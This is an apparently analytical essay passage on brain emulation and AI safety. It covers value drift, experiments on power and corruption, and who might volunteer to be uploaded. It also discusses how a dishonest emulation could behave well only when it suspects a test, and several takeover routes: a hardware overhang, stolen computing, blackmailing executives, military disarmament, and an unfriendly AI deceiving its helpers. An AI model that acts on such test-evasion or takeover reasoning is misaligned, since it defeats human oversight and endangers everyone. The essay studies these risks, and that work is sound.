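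The change is partly a matter of degree. The 2008 chapter's main concern was extreme modifications, whereas the later plan requires only enough intelligence to solve one problem. Even so, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Only about 120 billion people have ever been born, so probably nobody has ever reached it. The proposal goes no further because larger changes would add unnecessary risk. A commenter on the proposal objects that nobody knows how to raise intelligence while preserving preferences, in either humans or AI.

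Parents who chose embryos only for intelligence would do nothing to protect kindness, which is also the weakness of choosing among emulated variants. But each child would still grow up among other people, and researchers could study living families to see whether genes for intelligence also affect kindness. Institutions would have about twenty years to see how the first enhanced people turned out. A mistake would produce one dangerous person at a time, so embryo selection looks considerably safer than editing emulations, though it might be far too slow to help.

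### Going back, going slowly and asking first

Restoring an earlier version of an emulation reverses any change that somebody notices in time, but the emulation loses everything it has learned since. Errors in the first copy remain, because every saved version contains them. An emulation that likes its new values won't ask to be restored, so somebody else must control the backups and the hardware. They may not have much warning. The Parkinson's patients could take years to develop a problem, and Yudkowsky warns that some kinds of madness might be invisible at first.

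Small steps make it easier to find which change caused a sudden failure, but they don't help much against a slow decline. In the selection example, no personality test could reliably detect a loss of one point in a round. Testers who compared each version with the previous one might approve all fifty rounds, but comparing the latest version with the original would reveal a difference of 48 points. One suggestion is to leave a long time between rounds, so that each improved version can look for ways to limit further drift. But its values could drift for other reasons during those extra subjective years.

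Testers could also measure concern for strangers directly and reject variants that scored badly. But a score reflects both real concern and skill at seeming concerned, and a cleverer variant may have more of that skill. EVR could reason well about moral dilemmas, so an interview would have told testers little about how he would run his life. A better test would be to watch what a variant does over ten years of ordinary simulated work and family life, which would take less than four days at a thousand times human speed. No employer can test a human so thoroughly, but the method works only if the variant can't tell that the life is simulated, and few people would consent to such a test.

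Another safeguard is to ask the earlier self. People's approval of how they have changed is poor evidence that the changes were good, because they judge by the values they have now. One sceptic guesses that only a tenth of this approval reflects changes that the earlier self would have endorsed. With emulations, someone could run the original from her saved state, show her what her successor has been doing and let her decide whether it should continue. Her values wouldn't drift, because she would start from the same state each time.

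Her judgement could still be bad. A five-year-old in charge of his adult self would spend the money on sweets and toys, and many people who came to oppose slavery had once accepted it. A much cleverer successor might also win her approval by choosing what to show her. Her veto is therefore most useful while she can still understand what her successor is doing and why. Keeping her successor that understandable would put a fairly low limit on enhancement, and a rival who ignored the limit might soon be far ahead.

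## What the evidence says about power and about who would be emulated first

Having power over other people might also change an emulation's values, as it might change anyone's. Suppose a doctor who seems kind becomes the director of a hospital, and a year later she is steering contracts to her brother's firm. Power may have made her selfish. She may have been just as selfish before but lacked the opportunity to act on it. Or she may have wanted the job for what she could gain from it.

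These explanations call for different precautions. If power changes people, even a well-chosen emulation needs limits on what it can do or for how long. If power only reveals selfishness, good tests of character beforehand might be enough. If power attracts selfish people, relying on volunteers is a mistake. All three could be true at once, and it is hard to separate them by studying the careers of real leaders, because leaders aren't chosen at random.

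### Power over other students' money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment that assigned power at random. The students played a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the others have to accept the result. The researchers randomly chose 162 of the 478 participants, all business students at a Swiss university, to be leaders.

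Each leader made one anonymous decision for real money, with the followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could leave the payments at 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by costing the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers, who split the same total loss. Some had an extra option, which earned them 150 points and cost their followers 180.

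The team estimated how likely leaders were to enrich themselves at their followers' expense:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Because the researchers chose the leaders at random, selfish students can't have ended up with more power by seeking it. But power need not have changed anyone either. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction by a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

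U = L + lx − c · max(x − n, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting money, *x* is how much he takes and *l* is what he gains from each unit he takes. The most that other people consider acceptable to take is *n*, and *c* is his discomfort for each unit beyond that. He breaks the norm only if *l* is greater than *c*. The team theorizes that power lowers *c*.

Guilt may not work like that, however. A student who feels equally bad about cheating a little or a lot, and who needs 100 points to outweigh the guilt, would refuse the 50-point option and accept the 150-point one without any change in his character. Sharing the loss among three followers may also have eased leaders' consciences, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. They compare this to raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little. An emulation that could take one cent from each of a billion people would gain ten million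 dollars, and hardly any of them would notice.

The team's second experiment followed 168 leaders through fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone the result. All leaders began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more, and after ten rounds those 72 also received the more harmful option. The other 96 continued as before.

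Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the harmful option. Among those who said this, 81 per cent of leaders with extra power took money from their followers at least once in the last ten rounds, as did 53 per cent of leaders without it. About half of the more powerful leaders did so at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the others.

Even without extra power, most leaders broke a rule they had just endorsed. Opportunity alone was enough to produce much of the selfishness. Extra power increased it, but most clearly when the 150-point option was available. The effect of adding followers alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Stronger temptation explains this pattern at least as well as a change in character does.

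Weeks earlier, the leaders had filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who scored higher on honesty took less at the start, but there was no sign that honesty kept them from taking more as their power grew. This is probably the experiment's most worrying result for anyone hoping to choose a safe emulation.

Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better way to tell whether power changes people. Researchers could give a leader more followers and options elsewhere without changing his dealings with his first follower. If he then treated the first follower worse, a bigger temptation couldn't explain it.

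An emulation's power would differ enormously from that of the student leaders in this experiment, who earned $59 on average, had at most three followers and ran no risk of punishment. The experiment may make people look worse than they are, because somebody who takes a few dollars from a classmate might never cut off a hospital's electricity. But an emulation might also have centuries to grow used to obedience, or to surround itself with people who make excuses for it, while the student leaders had only fifteen rounds.

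### Empathy and hormones

Power could make an emulation dangerous even without making it greedy. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which powerful people ignored advice, were overconfident and were worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. In other research, powerful people also showed less compassion for those who were suffering. These effects could make an emulation indifferent to others.

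The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Many experiments only ask participants to imagine or remember having power, and participants may guess what the researchers expect. Some well-known findings have also failed to replicate. The review article *On power and its corrupting effects* repeats a claim that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone and lowers the stress hormone cortisol. A larger replication found neither change, and the lead researcher on the original experiment has disowned the result.

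Mead (2018) notes that not everyone misuses power. In earlier experiments that Bendahan and colleagues cite, power made people more self-interested mainly if they didn't see being moral as central to who they were, or if they treated relationships as exchanges of favours. People who pay more attention to others' needs may become more generous when they have power. If so, choosing the right person to emulate would help more than the honesty result implies. But the experiments measured different traits, so we can't easily tell which result would apply to an emulation.

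Bendahan and colleagues found that power had more than twice as much effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. This could matter for emulations, because builders might be able to turn down simulated testosterone. Mead examined narcissism, especially its exploitative and entitled side, as a possible link between power and corruption.

Editing how testosterone affects an emulated mind would be a poor safeguard on present evidence. A large study of young adults, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, found no relation between the testosterone in people's hair and how much they shared in a dictator game. The study didn't give some participants more power than others, so it didn't test the same claim. But the combined effect of testosterone and power was found in 168 students, and it needs to be replicated before anyone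 edits a mind because of it.

### Rulers are not a random sample

Dearnaley's main historical evidence against trusting emulations is how autocrats have behaved. They had far more power than any student in a laboratory, but they were also unusual people before they gained it. Most wanted to rule, defeated their rivals, and then survived attempts to remove them. Ruthlessness helps at every stage. If 50 politicians in a thousand are ruthless, and each of them is twenty times as likely as any of the others to become an autocrat, then about half of all autocrats will be ruthless even if power never changes anybody.

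Following one ruler over time avoids comparing different people, but the reason for a change in his behavior can still be unclear. A dictator who becomes harsher may have changed as a person, may have stopped pretending to be milder than he was, or may feel less safe because he has made so many enemies.

Rulers who didn't have to fight for their power are better evidence. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and after becoming king in 1975, Juan Carlos helped replace the dictatorship with a democracy. But some rulers who inherited their power have been brutal. Even these cases are weak evidence of how an ordinary person would act after suddenly becoming powerful, since most heirs grow up expecting to rule and many depend on nobles, generals or parliaments.

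How good a guide dictators are to the behaviour of emulations therefore depends on how the first person to be emulated is chosen. They are a fairly good guide if rival companies or armies race to build the first emulation and the winner scans its own leader, because that process resembles a coup. It wouldn't matter much to outsiders whether power had corrupted the leader or ambition had brought him to power. Dictators are a much worse guide if a committee scans someone who never sought the role, such as a retired nurse.

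### Who approves of uploading

Some AI safety researchers worry that uploading would appeal most to callous people, who could then use it to dominate everyone else. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this among 1,007 native English speakers recruited online.

The participants read a story set in 2050 about Henry Willington, a brain researcher who doesn't want to wait for permission to experiment on humans. He injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time while a computer copies what each cell does. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. They then answered nine questions about his decision, including how moral it was and whether he deserved punishment. They had already filled in a questionnaire, with statements such as "Most people can be manipulated", that measured Machiavellianism,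 a tendency to manipulate people in a cold and calculating way.

Participants who were more Machiavellian approved of Henry slightly more, but the correlation of 0.18 accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in approval. Disgust about sexual matters (−0.32) and the belief that it is acceptable to harm one person to save several (0.26) were both more strongly correlated with approval.

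The team had not predicted the link with Machiavellianism. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction about psychopathy, which involves more impulsiveness and less planning. The predicted link was weak and disappeared after a small change to the statistical model, so they tried Machiavellianism instead. The new link remained in several versions of the analysis, but it still needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

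Even a weak correlation can matter if volunteers are rare. If approval and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve, and only the 1 per cent who approve most would volunteer, the average volunteer would be more Machiavellian than about 68 per cent of the population. About 6 per cent of volunteers would be as Machiavellian as the top 2.3 per cent of the general population. Such people would be almost three times as common as usual, but still a small minority of volunteers.

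This calculation assumes that approval leads to volunteering, but the survey didn't ask participants whether they would upload themselves. Henry also breaks the rules on human experiments, and manipulative people may mind this less whatever the experiment is. They might not want to be in his position, because an emulation depends completely on whoever controls its computer, and somebody who thinks most people can be manipulated may not want to trust a stranger that much.

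An earlier set of studies gives some reason for doubt. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 952 people in the United States and Finland. In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library completed a personality test that included honesty-humility, a trait roughly opposite to Machiavellianism, and their scores on it had no significant association with approval of mind upload. But a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time, so the two results may not conflict.

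An interest in science fiction predicted approval in all four samples. The team measured fear of death in only one sample, where it also predicted approval, though less reliably. Approval did not depend on whether the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) used the same 1,007 people as the Machiavellianism survey. Approval of Henry averaged 4.6 out of 7 among those who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure, and 3.9 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered also approved less, and this correlation (−0.19) was about as strong as the one with Machiavellianism. On this evidence, an early volunteer might be Machiavellian, but might equally be a science fiction fan who is afraid of dying or a person who feels insignificant.

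### Who would choose the first subjects

Someone other than the volunteers would pay for the scan and choose among them, and would probably have priorities other than kindness to outsiders.

The first scans will probably destroy the brain and produce damaged copies, so a wealthy founder who mainly wants to live has good reason to let other people be scanned first. He would take his turn once the method worked, which is also when emulations would start to become powerful. Careful testing of the earliest subjects would therefore do little to protect anyone from him.

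People who are about to die have much less to lose, so they might volunteer for a procedure with a one in ten chance of success, when a healthy person would refuse anything below 99 per cent. Many would be old, and some would have illnesses or take drugs that affect the brain, so the emulation might preserve a personality that their families no longer fully recognised.

Other candidates are dead people whose bodies or brains were preserved at very low temperature in the hope of later revival, a practice called cryonics. Builders would probably choose the best-preserved brain, whatever sort of person it came from. They couldn't interview the person or record the brain at work, so they would have to rely on letters and relatives to learn what the person was like. The person may have agreed to be revived, but not to be copied a million times or to run a power station.

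An employer would look for skill and reliability, and perhaps for willingness to work for very little pay, which Hanson expects lenders to favour. A state might prefer a weapons scientist or an intelligence officer, and would care more about loyalty to itself than about fairness to foreigners. An intelligence officer might be honest with her superiors but deceive other people as part of her job.

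A public body could select the first people to be emulated on the basis of character. It could also invite people who had not applied, which would help if power attracts selfish people. Drawing names at random from a large group of suitable people would make it harder for ambitious candidates to arrange their own selection. But the public body would need control of the technology before a company or an army chose whom to emulate.

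### Testing a candidate

As an example with invented figures, if 5 per cent of candidates would abuse great power, a test might catch 80 per cent of them but wrongly reject 10 per cent of the others. Of a thousand candidates, 10 dangerous and 855 safe ones would pass, so the test would cut the risk of choosing a dangerous person from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A second test of the same quality would cut it to about 0.3 per cent if its errors were independent of the first test's.

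The two tests probably wouldn't be independent, because a skilled liar could pass both. Laakasuo's participants had no reason to hide their opinions of other people, but hardly anyone competing to become the first emulation would agree that he likes to manipulate others. A person's past is harder to fake, but few candidates will ever have held much power. In the Swiss experiment, honesty predicted how leaders behaved at first much better than how they responded to gaining more power.

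Copies would allow much better experiments than researchers can run on students, because the same person could live through the same period in two different roles. Testers could put one copy in charge of a simulated company for ten years while a second copy from the same saved state worked there as an ordinary employee, then give both the same chance to steal. If only the former manager stole, power had probably changed her, since both copies began with the same character and had lived equally long. If both stole, the original was probably already dishonest.

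Even a long run of good test results would leave some risk. If a copy behaved well in a thousand independent trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar situations. At that rate, a thousand copies that each made a thousand such decisions could do up to 3,000 harmful things. The trials also wouldn't be fully independent, because copies from the same state would tend to make the same choices.

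There is also the problem that an emulation may know about the tests. She would probably have heard of them before her scan, and a dishonest emulation would have every reason to behave well until she was sure that nobody was testing her. Let *q* be the chance she gives to being in a test, *G* what she would gain from abusing her power in real life, and *B* what she would lose if testers caught her. Abuse is worthwhile to her only if

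(1 − q)G > qB

If she would lose ten times as much by being caught as she could gain by misbehaving, she would behave whenever she thought the chance of a test was above one in eleven. Testers would therefore learn little about her character from her good behaviour, but the same uncertainty could keep her behaving well in real use, as long as she never learned to tell tests from real use.

That would get harder to ensure as she became more powerful. Testers can fake a bribe or an unlocked safe, but probably not a whole country's electricity grid, with millions of customers who complain in their own words. An emulation in charge of a real grid would have less reason than ever before to suspect a test, and could do far more harm.

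## Whether one emulation or group of copies could seize control

An emulation that ran one country's electricity grid could do terrible damage, but other countries could still act against it. To seize control of the world, an emulation or a group of copies would have to become stronger than all its opponents before they could stop it or catch up. Its chances depend heavily on how many copies can run when emulation first works, which in turn depends on what had been holding emulation back.

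### The last obstacle to fall

An emulation project needs fast enough computers, a way to scan a brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning and modelling as largely independent problems, so either could take much longer than the other.

The first emulation could hardly overpower anybody if computing power were the last requirement to be met. Scientists would already have a good scan and a good model, but they would have to wait until computers were cheap enough for somebody to just afford one emulation. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, the economist James Miller (2008) imagines a group with $300 million that rents computers when nobody else needs them. The group might get $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, and the emulation might still take ten seconds to think what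 a person thinks in one. Further copies would have to wait for more hardware, and everyone would know years ahead that cheap emulations were coming.

If scanning or neuroscience is the last part of the technology to be ready, computers will have kept improving while it was developed. When the first emulation works, there may already be enough hardware to run a million copies, or fewer copies at very high speed. Salamon assumed this hardware overhang in her example of the four thousand years.

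Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, describes a talk in which he and Shulman made this argument about designed AI. An early breakthrough would use nearly all the computing power its builders could afford, so growth would at first be no faster than hardware growth. A late breakthrough would be sudden, and Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. He suggests working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that computing power is the last obstacle to emulation. But he admits that if the neuroscience stalls anyway, emulation will have the same overhang.

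A gradual arrival would give people time both to prepare and to race each other. Miller expects governments to spend trillions of dollars once cheap emulations are obviously coming. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone go slowly, but each would do better by taking risks, whatever the other did.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) suggests that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If five hundred people's scans were already in storage when somebody solved the modelling problem, five hundred different people could be emulated at about the same time. If scanning came last, copies of the first person scanned might fill all the available hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg are less sure of this than they are that emulation is safer if it comes sooner,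 while computers are slower. The argument would fail if one company owned all the scans and chose to emulate only its founder.

### How many copies the world's AI chips could run

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. The H100 rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Together, the world's AI chips could therefore do about 3.2 × 10²² such operations a second.

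The 2008 roadmap estimated how much computing one emulation would need at different levels of detail. AI Impacts (2015) lists the figures for the three levels that the workshop's participants found most plausible as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second. The simplest level tracks when each neuron fires and how strong its connections are. The next adds the electrical state of every small section of each cell, and the third adds much of the cell's chemistry.

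Dividing the world's capacity by each figure gives the number of copies that could run at human speed. The last column assumes that capacity grows for ten years at 2.6-fold a year, the latest annual rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

| Level of detail | Operations per second for one copy | Copies at the end of 2025 | Copies after ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 | 450 million |
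| Electrical state of each section | 10²² | 3 | 45,000 |
| Some of the chemistry | 10²⁵ | None (one copy at about 1/300 of human speed) | 45 |

Modelling the brain at the next level of detail cuts the number of copies from about 32,000 to three, so no argument about takeover can be much more certain than this table. The true numbers could easily be lower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chips often perform below their specifications, and a brain model might need more precise numbers than 8 bits allow. Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. The roadmap estimates that even the simplest model would need about 8,000 terabytes, the fast memory of 100,000 H100s. That would reduce the 32,000 copies to about 160, unless engineers found a way to use slower and cheaper memory.

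Computing would still have been a serious obstacle if scanning and modelling had both worked by the end of 2025. Even ignoring memory, one copy of the simplest kind of emulation would have needed 500 chips costing tens of thousands of dollars each, or $10 million or more in total. OpenAI's share of the world's chips, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could have run 3,400 of these copies, or one copy of the next simplest kind at a third of human speed.

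Ten more years of growth would change this completely for the simplest model, but not for the most detailed one. Epoch AI doubts that the leading AI companies can keep expanding their computing at this pace for long without an economic transformation, so the last column is more an illustration than a forecast. But companies are buying these chips for designed AI, and will keep buying them whether or not emulation progresses. Because emulation seems so far off, the early and gentle arrival that Sandberg hoped for in 2010 now looks less likely, unless emulating a brain requires the models that need more computing.

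### A lead of one year

Hanson and Shulman argued about the first project's prospects on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008. In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden, explosive gain in power), Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He expects most to fail. He thinks that after one succeeded, its rivals would attract much more money, and he finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

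The leader would spend that time making its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects it to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, and then to find further savings hard. It would start selling emulations once they cost much less than human workers. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them, and the first group to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one cheaply.

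He accepts that the winner's owners might make trillions of dollars and that its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he doesn't expect the winner to take over, because information leaks. Humans got so far ahead of other animals because the animals couldn't copy human inventions, but the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

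Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), starts at the moment when the leader can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than an engineer's salary. From then on, the project doesn't need to hire experts, only to find hardware. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* the amount of hardware and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

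ds/dt = h · e(s)

because *h* times *e* researchers are at work, and *e* rises as they learn.

As an invented example, suppose 3,000 people have worked on the problem for ten years, so *s* is 30,000. A government then gives the project enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers, who can do as much work in 11 days as the humans did in ten years. If every doubling of *s* also doubles *e*, both keep doubling about every eight days, and within a month the same computers can run 16 times as many researchers. If each doubling of *s* raises *e* by only a fifth, each doubling of *s* takes longer than the last, and *e* rises only about threefold in a year.

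With a one-year lead, the project would be unstoppable in the first case, but in the second a rival could match it with three times as much hardware. We can't tell from Shulman's equation who is right, because the answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Hanson predicted that the easy savings would soon run out, which is close to the second case.

A million researchers might also be held up waiting for one another's results. Sandberg argues that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next. This would slow emulated researchers less than most scientists, because they would be testing software. By running an altered copy at a thousand times human speed, they could find out in about nine hours whether it stayed sane for a year. But each test would use hardware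 that could have run another researcher.

### Renting out copies or keeping them

Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. Suppose a copy of an engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and could earn $200,000 working for somebody else. If the leader keeps her in its own laboratory, it gives up the $200,000 that a rival would pay to hire her. She costs both the same, so the leader has more money than its rival but is no better at research. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices. Hanson answered that if this were such an advantage, companies in general would join huge cooperatives to trade with one another at cost, and they don't.

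Hanson's accounting is correct if the leader would rent copies to anyone, but Shulman doubts that it would. Selling the technology would soon end the leader's monopoly, whereas keeping the emulations for research would make its technology more valuable every month. Its rivals then couldn't hire the engineer at any price. Hanson and Shulman disagree largely about whether a company could resist the immediate revenue and keep its secret for long enough. Shulman points out that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and armies for much longer. The Soviet Union learned about the American atomic bomb partly because some scientists on the project were communists, and he thinks copies of carefully chosen, loyal people would leak less.

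Hanson doubts that the copies would be loyal. He argues that a company seeking profits would scan people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and that such people are unlikely to be fanatics. He adds that twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions. But Hanson had said only that a takeover was hard to imagine without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, and Shulman argues that copying would provide the cartel, because a million copies of one expert would begin with exactly the same aims. Shulman developed this idea two years later in his paper on superorganisms.

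The project would still need hardware. Shulman expects the government to take over any company whose success became known, and then to give the project much of the nation's computing capacity. If the company kept its success secret, its emulations could earn money by selling music, games and books online, without sending their own software to customers who might steal it. The company could also secretly persuade, bribe or blackmail a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with access to data centres.

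Both plans might be easier now, because so few people control the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. About 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China. An American government could therefore seize most of the world's AI chips without invading another country, which no other government could do. But the five companies would quickly notice a threat to their most valuable property, and they have the lawyers to fight it in court.

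Miller raised a different objection, that a rival likely to succeed could borrow all the money it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that lenders would have to believe courts could still make the borrower repay them. If the borrower might soon be more powerful than the courts, the lenders would be relying on its honour. The same problem affects any bargain with a project that might take over. The project could offer shares of the future to everyone who agreed not to interfere, but nobody could make it keep its promise once it had won.

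### War and disarmament

In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman describes how a leading country might use emulations to take control of the world. It would scan only clever, loyal experts and test the copies thoroughly. Some copies would run military robots and watch the population, making rebellion hopeless. Foreign powers would hold back because an attack would mean nuclear war. The other copies would do research at thousands of times human speed until the country could disarm everyone else.

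Hanson said the comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that war is rare and getting rarer, and that people who plan for total war make it more likely. He thought emulation would be like any other technology that lets one producer undercut another. Firms and countries would adopt emulations because they were profitable, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for war.

Shulman answered that trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. A conqueror usually gains by leaving people alive to work and pay taxes. If emulations did all the work for less than it costs to feed a human, a ruler would need some other reason to treat people well. Shulman also pointed out that the victims of most genocides in the past century belonged to unusually prosperous minorities. Humans living on their investments would be such a minority. This weakens Hanson's comparison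 with groups who live together and rarely revolt.

Shulman thought a race for such a prize could end safely only through treaties with inspections or the good motives of whoever was ahead, and he preferred treaties. He expected most leaders to begin by disarming other countries, and to kill only as many people as necessary to stop rivals from developing the same technology.

Hanson seems right about a world where several companies sell emulations and customers can switch between them. The exchange gave less reason to think that governments would allow such a world to develop. Shulman compared letting a private company release emulations without control to letting private citizens own nuclear missiles. If a government took over the first successful project, Hanson's commercial reasons for sharing the technology would be much weaker, though a democracy might still share it with its allies.

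### If computing time can be stolen

A small group could also get hardware by breaking into other people's computers. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if processing time is easy to steal.

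Theft of computing is much more dangerous when there is an overhang, meaning that existing hardware could already run many copies. If an escaped emulation and each of its copies took a week to steal enough computing for another copy, there would be about 33,000 copies after 15 weeks. That is roughly as many as all the AI chips of 2025 could run using the simplest brain model. If emulation required the next level of detail, stealing all those chips would provide enough computing for only three copies.

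Breaking into personal computers wouldn't help an emulation much, since even the simplest copy would need the equivalent of 500 powerful chips, connected closely enough to exchange signals quickly. It would have to get into a large data centre and hide from an owner who could be renting those chips to someone else. The concentration of computing in large data centres makes defence easier, because a few competent companies could protect most of the world's capacity, but it also means that a single security failure could be enormous. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, enough to run some 8,000 of the simplest copies.

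Whether secrecy or openness is safer also depends on computer security. If computers can be secured, Eckersley and Sandberg think open development would reduce the risk, because many groups could have emulation at about the same time, so nobody would have a long lead, and outsiders could check the software. But if computers can't be secured, publishing the software would let anyone who broke into a data centre fill it with copies. Secrecy would limit the number of people who could try. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour the view that computers can be secured, so they recommend open science and free software.

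This advice depends on a prediction about security when emulation first works, and designed AI could change the balance between attackers and defenders before then. A system that is good at finding software flaws helps both. The owner of a data centre can use it to check a program before installing it, but an attacker can use it on every program that the owner hasn't yet repaired. The time between finding a flaw and fixing it would matter more once emulations exist, because a fast attacker could do a great deal in a day.

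Researchers could perhaps wait to publish their software until it is clearer whether computers can be made secure, since they can always publish later but can't take back what they have released. Waiting is also risky, because one group might build up a long lead without others knowing.

### Compared with takeover by an unfriendly AI

An unfriendly AI would have the same advantages of copying, speed and coordination as an emulation, and could sell services online or blackmail an executive just as easily.

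A designed AI would probably need much less hardware than an emulation. OpenAI trains its models and serves a vast number of users on chips that could run at most 3,400 emulations. Designed AI therefore does far more work per chip than an emulation would, and a few stolen machines might be enough for a dangerous system. An emulation that needed 500 chips to run would be easier to find and switch off.

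A designed AI might also be easier to improve than an emulation. In his comments on the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky counted emulations as modified humans and expected their brains to be very hard to alter without superhuman intelligence. He was therefore surprised that Hanson expected such large reductions in the computing power they would need. He argued that any technique that could run an emulation on a thousandth of the computing power without driving it insane could probably make it smarter too. Hanson answered that the reductions were relative to a first emulation with far more detail than it needed. The table gives him some support, since dropping from the second level of detail to the first would cut the computing power required by a factor of ten thousand. This wouldn't make the emulation more intelligent, but the same hardware could run ten thousand times as many copies, which could be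 just as useful for a takeover.

Emulations and AIs differ more in their motives. Nearly any goal gives an indifferent AI some reason to take control, since people might otherwise switch it off or use resources it wants. Many emulations would not want to rule anyone, but in Shulman's account, a group might still seize power for decent reasons. Social democrats or libertarians who were ahead might fear that holding back would let somebody worse win or lead to the kind of competition that worries Bostrom.

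Such a group might not stay decent. Shulman gives the example of the ten thousand most senior party members in North Korea, who would each get a million times as much if they divided all future resources among themselves instead of among ten billion people. He wouldn't be surprised if they did so, given the chance. He thinks a group that began with noble intentions could gradually come to the same decision. Still, people would be alive in the meantime and might be able to bargain with the group or appeal to its conscience, which an unfriendly AI would not have.

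Emulations would also find it easier than an unfriendly AI to win human allies. The AI would have to deceive or pay its helpers, who would have good reason to turn against it if they discovered its goals. An emulated general might have a family, a reputation and officers who had served under her for twenty years, and soldiers who would never obey a machine might obey her. The most plausible takeover by emulations therefore begins inside a government, with human help, and looks more like a coup than an escape from a laboratory. The same ties could also hold the general back, because her friends could talk her out of it or warn others.

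Emulations of other people could oppose her, but designed AI might be a more dangerous rival. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, one contributor assumes that designed AI will arrive long before emulation, and expects that a capable one could fairly easily hack or enslave an emulated person. Emulations in such a world would have little chance of seizing control of it, but whoever controlled the AI might be able to use them.

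## Whether emulation research would bring unfriendly AI sooner

Emulated people could help make powerful AI safe only if they arrived before it or very soon after. But the research needed to create them might also help AI developers, and so bring unfriendly AI sooner. How much this matters depends on how close emulation is, and on whether people who don't want to emulate anyone could use the partial results.

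### Brain emulation in 2026

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. Neuroscientists have had one for a tiny worm for nearly forty years, and in 2024 they completed one for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. For mammals they have only fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The sample has more than 500 million synapses, and the data include recordings from more than 70,000 neurons, according to an earlier preprint quoted in a reader's comment on Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the sample, and a human brain more than a million times larger.

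Simulating an animal from its connectome has proved harder than mapping the connectome. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation of the worm can move but can't learn. Most such models keep the strength of every synapse fixed, so even a good one might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), from the San Francisco company Eon Systems, claims 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" for a model of the fly's brain. The model specifies which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. The company linked this model to a simulated body. In Eon Systems' *Embodied brain emulation*, sugar on the body's legs or mouthparts activates the matching taste neurons in the model, and the simulated fly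 then slows down, turns and feeds.

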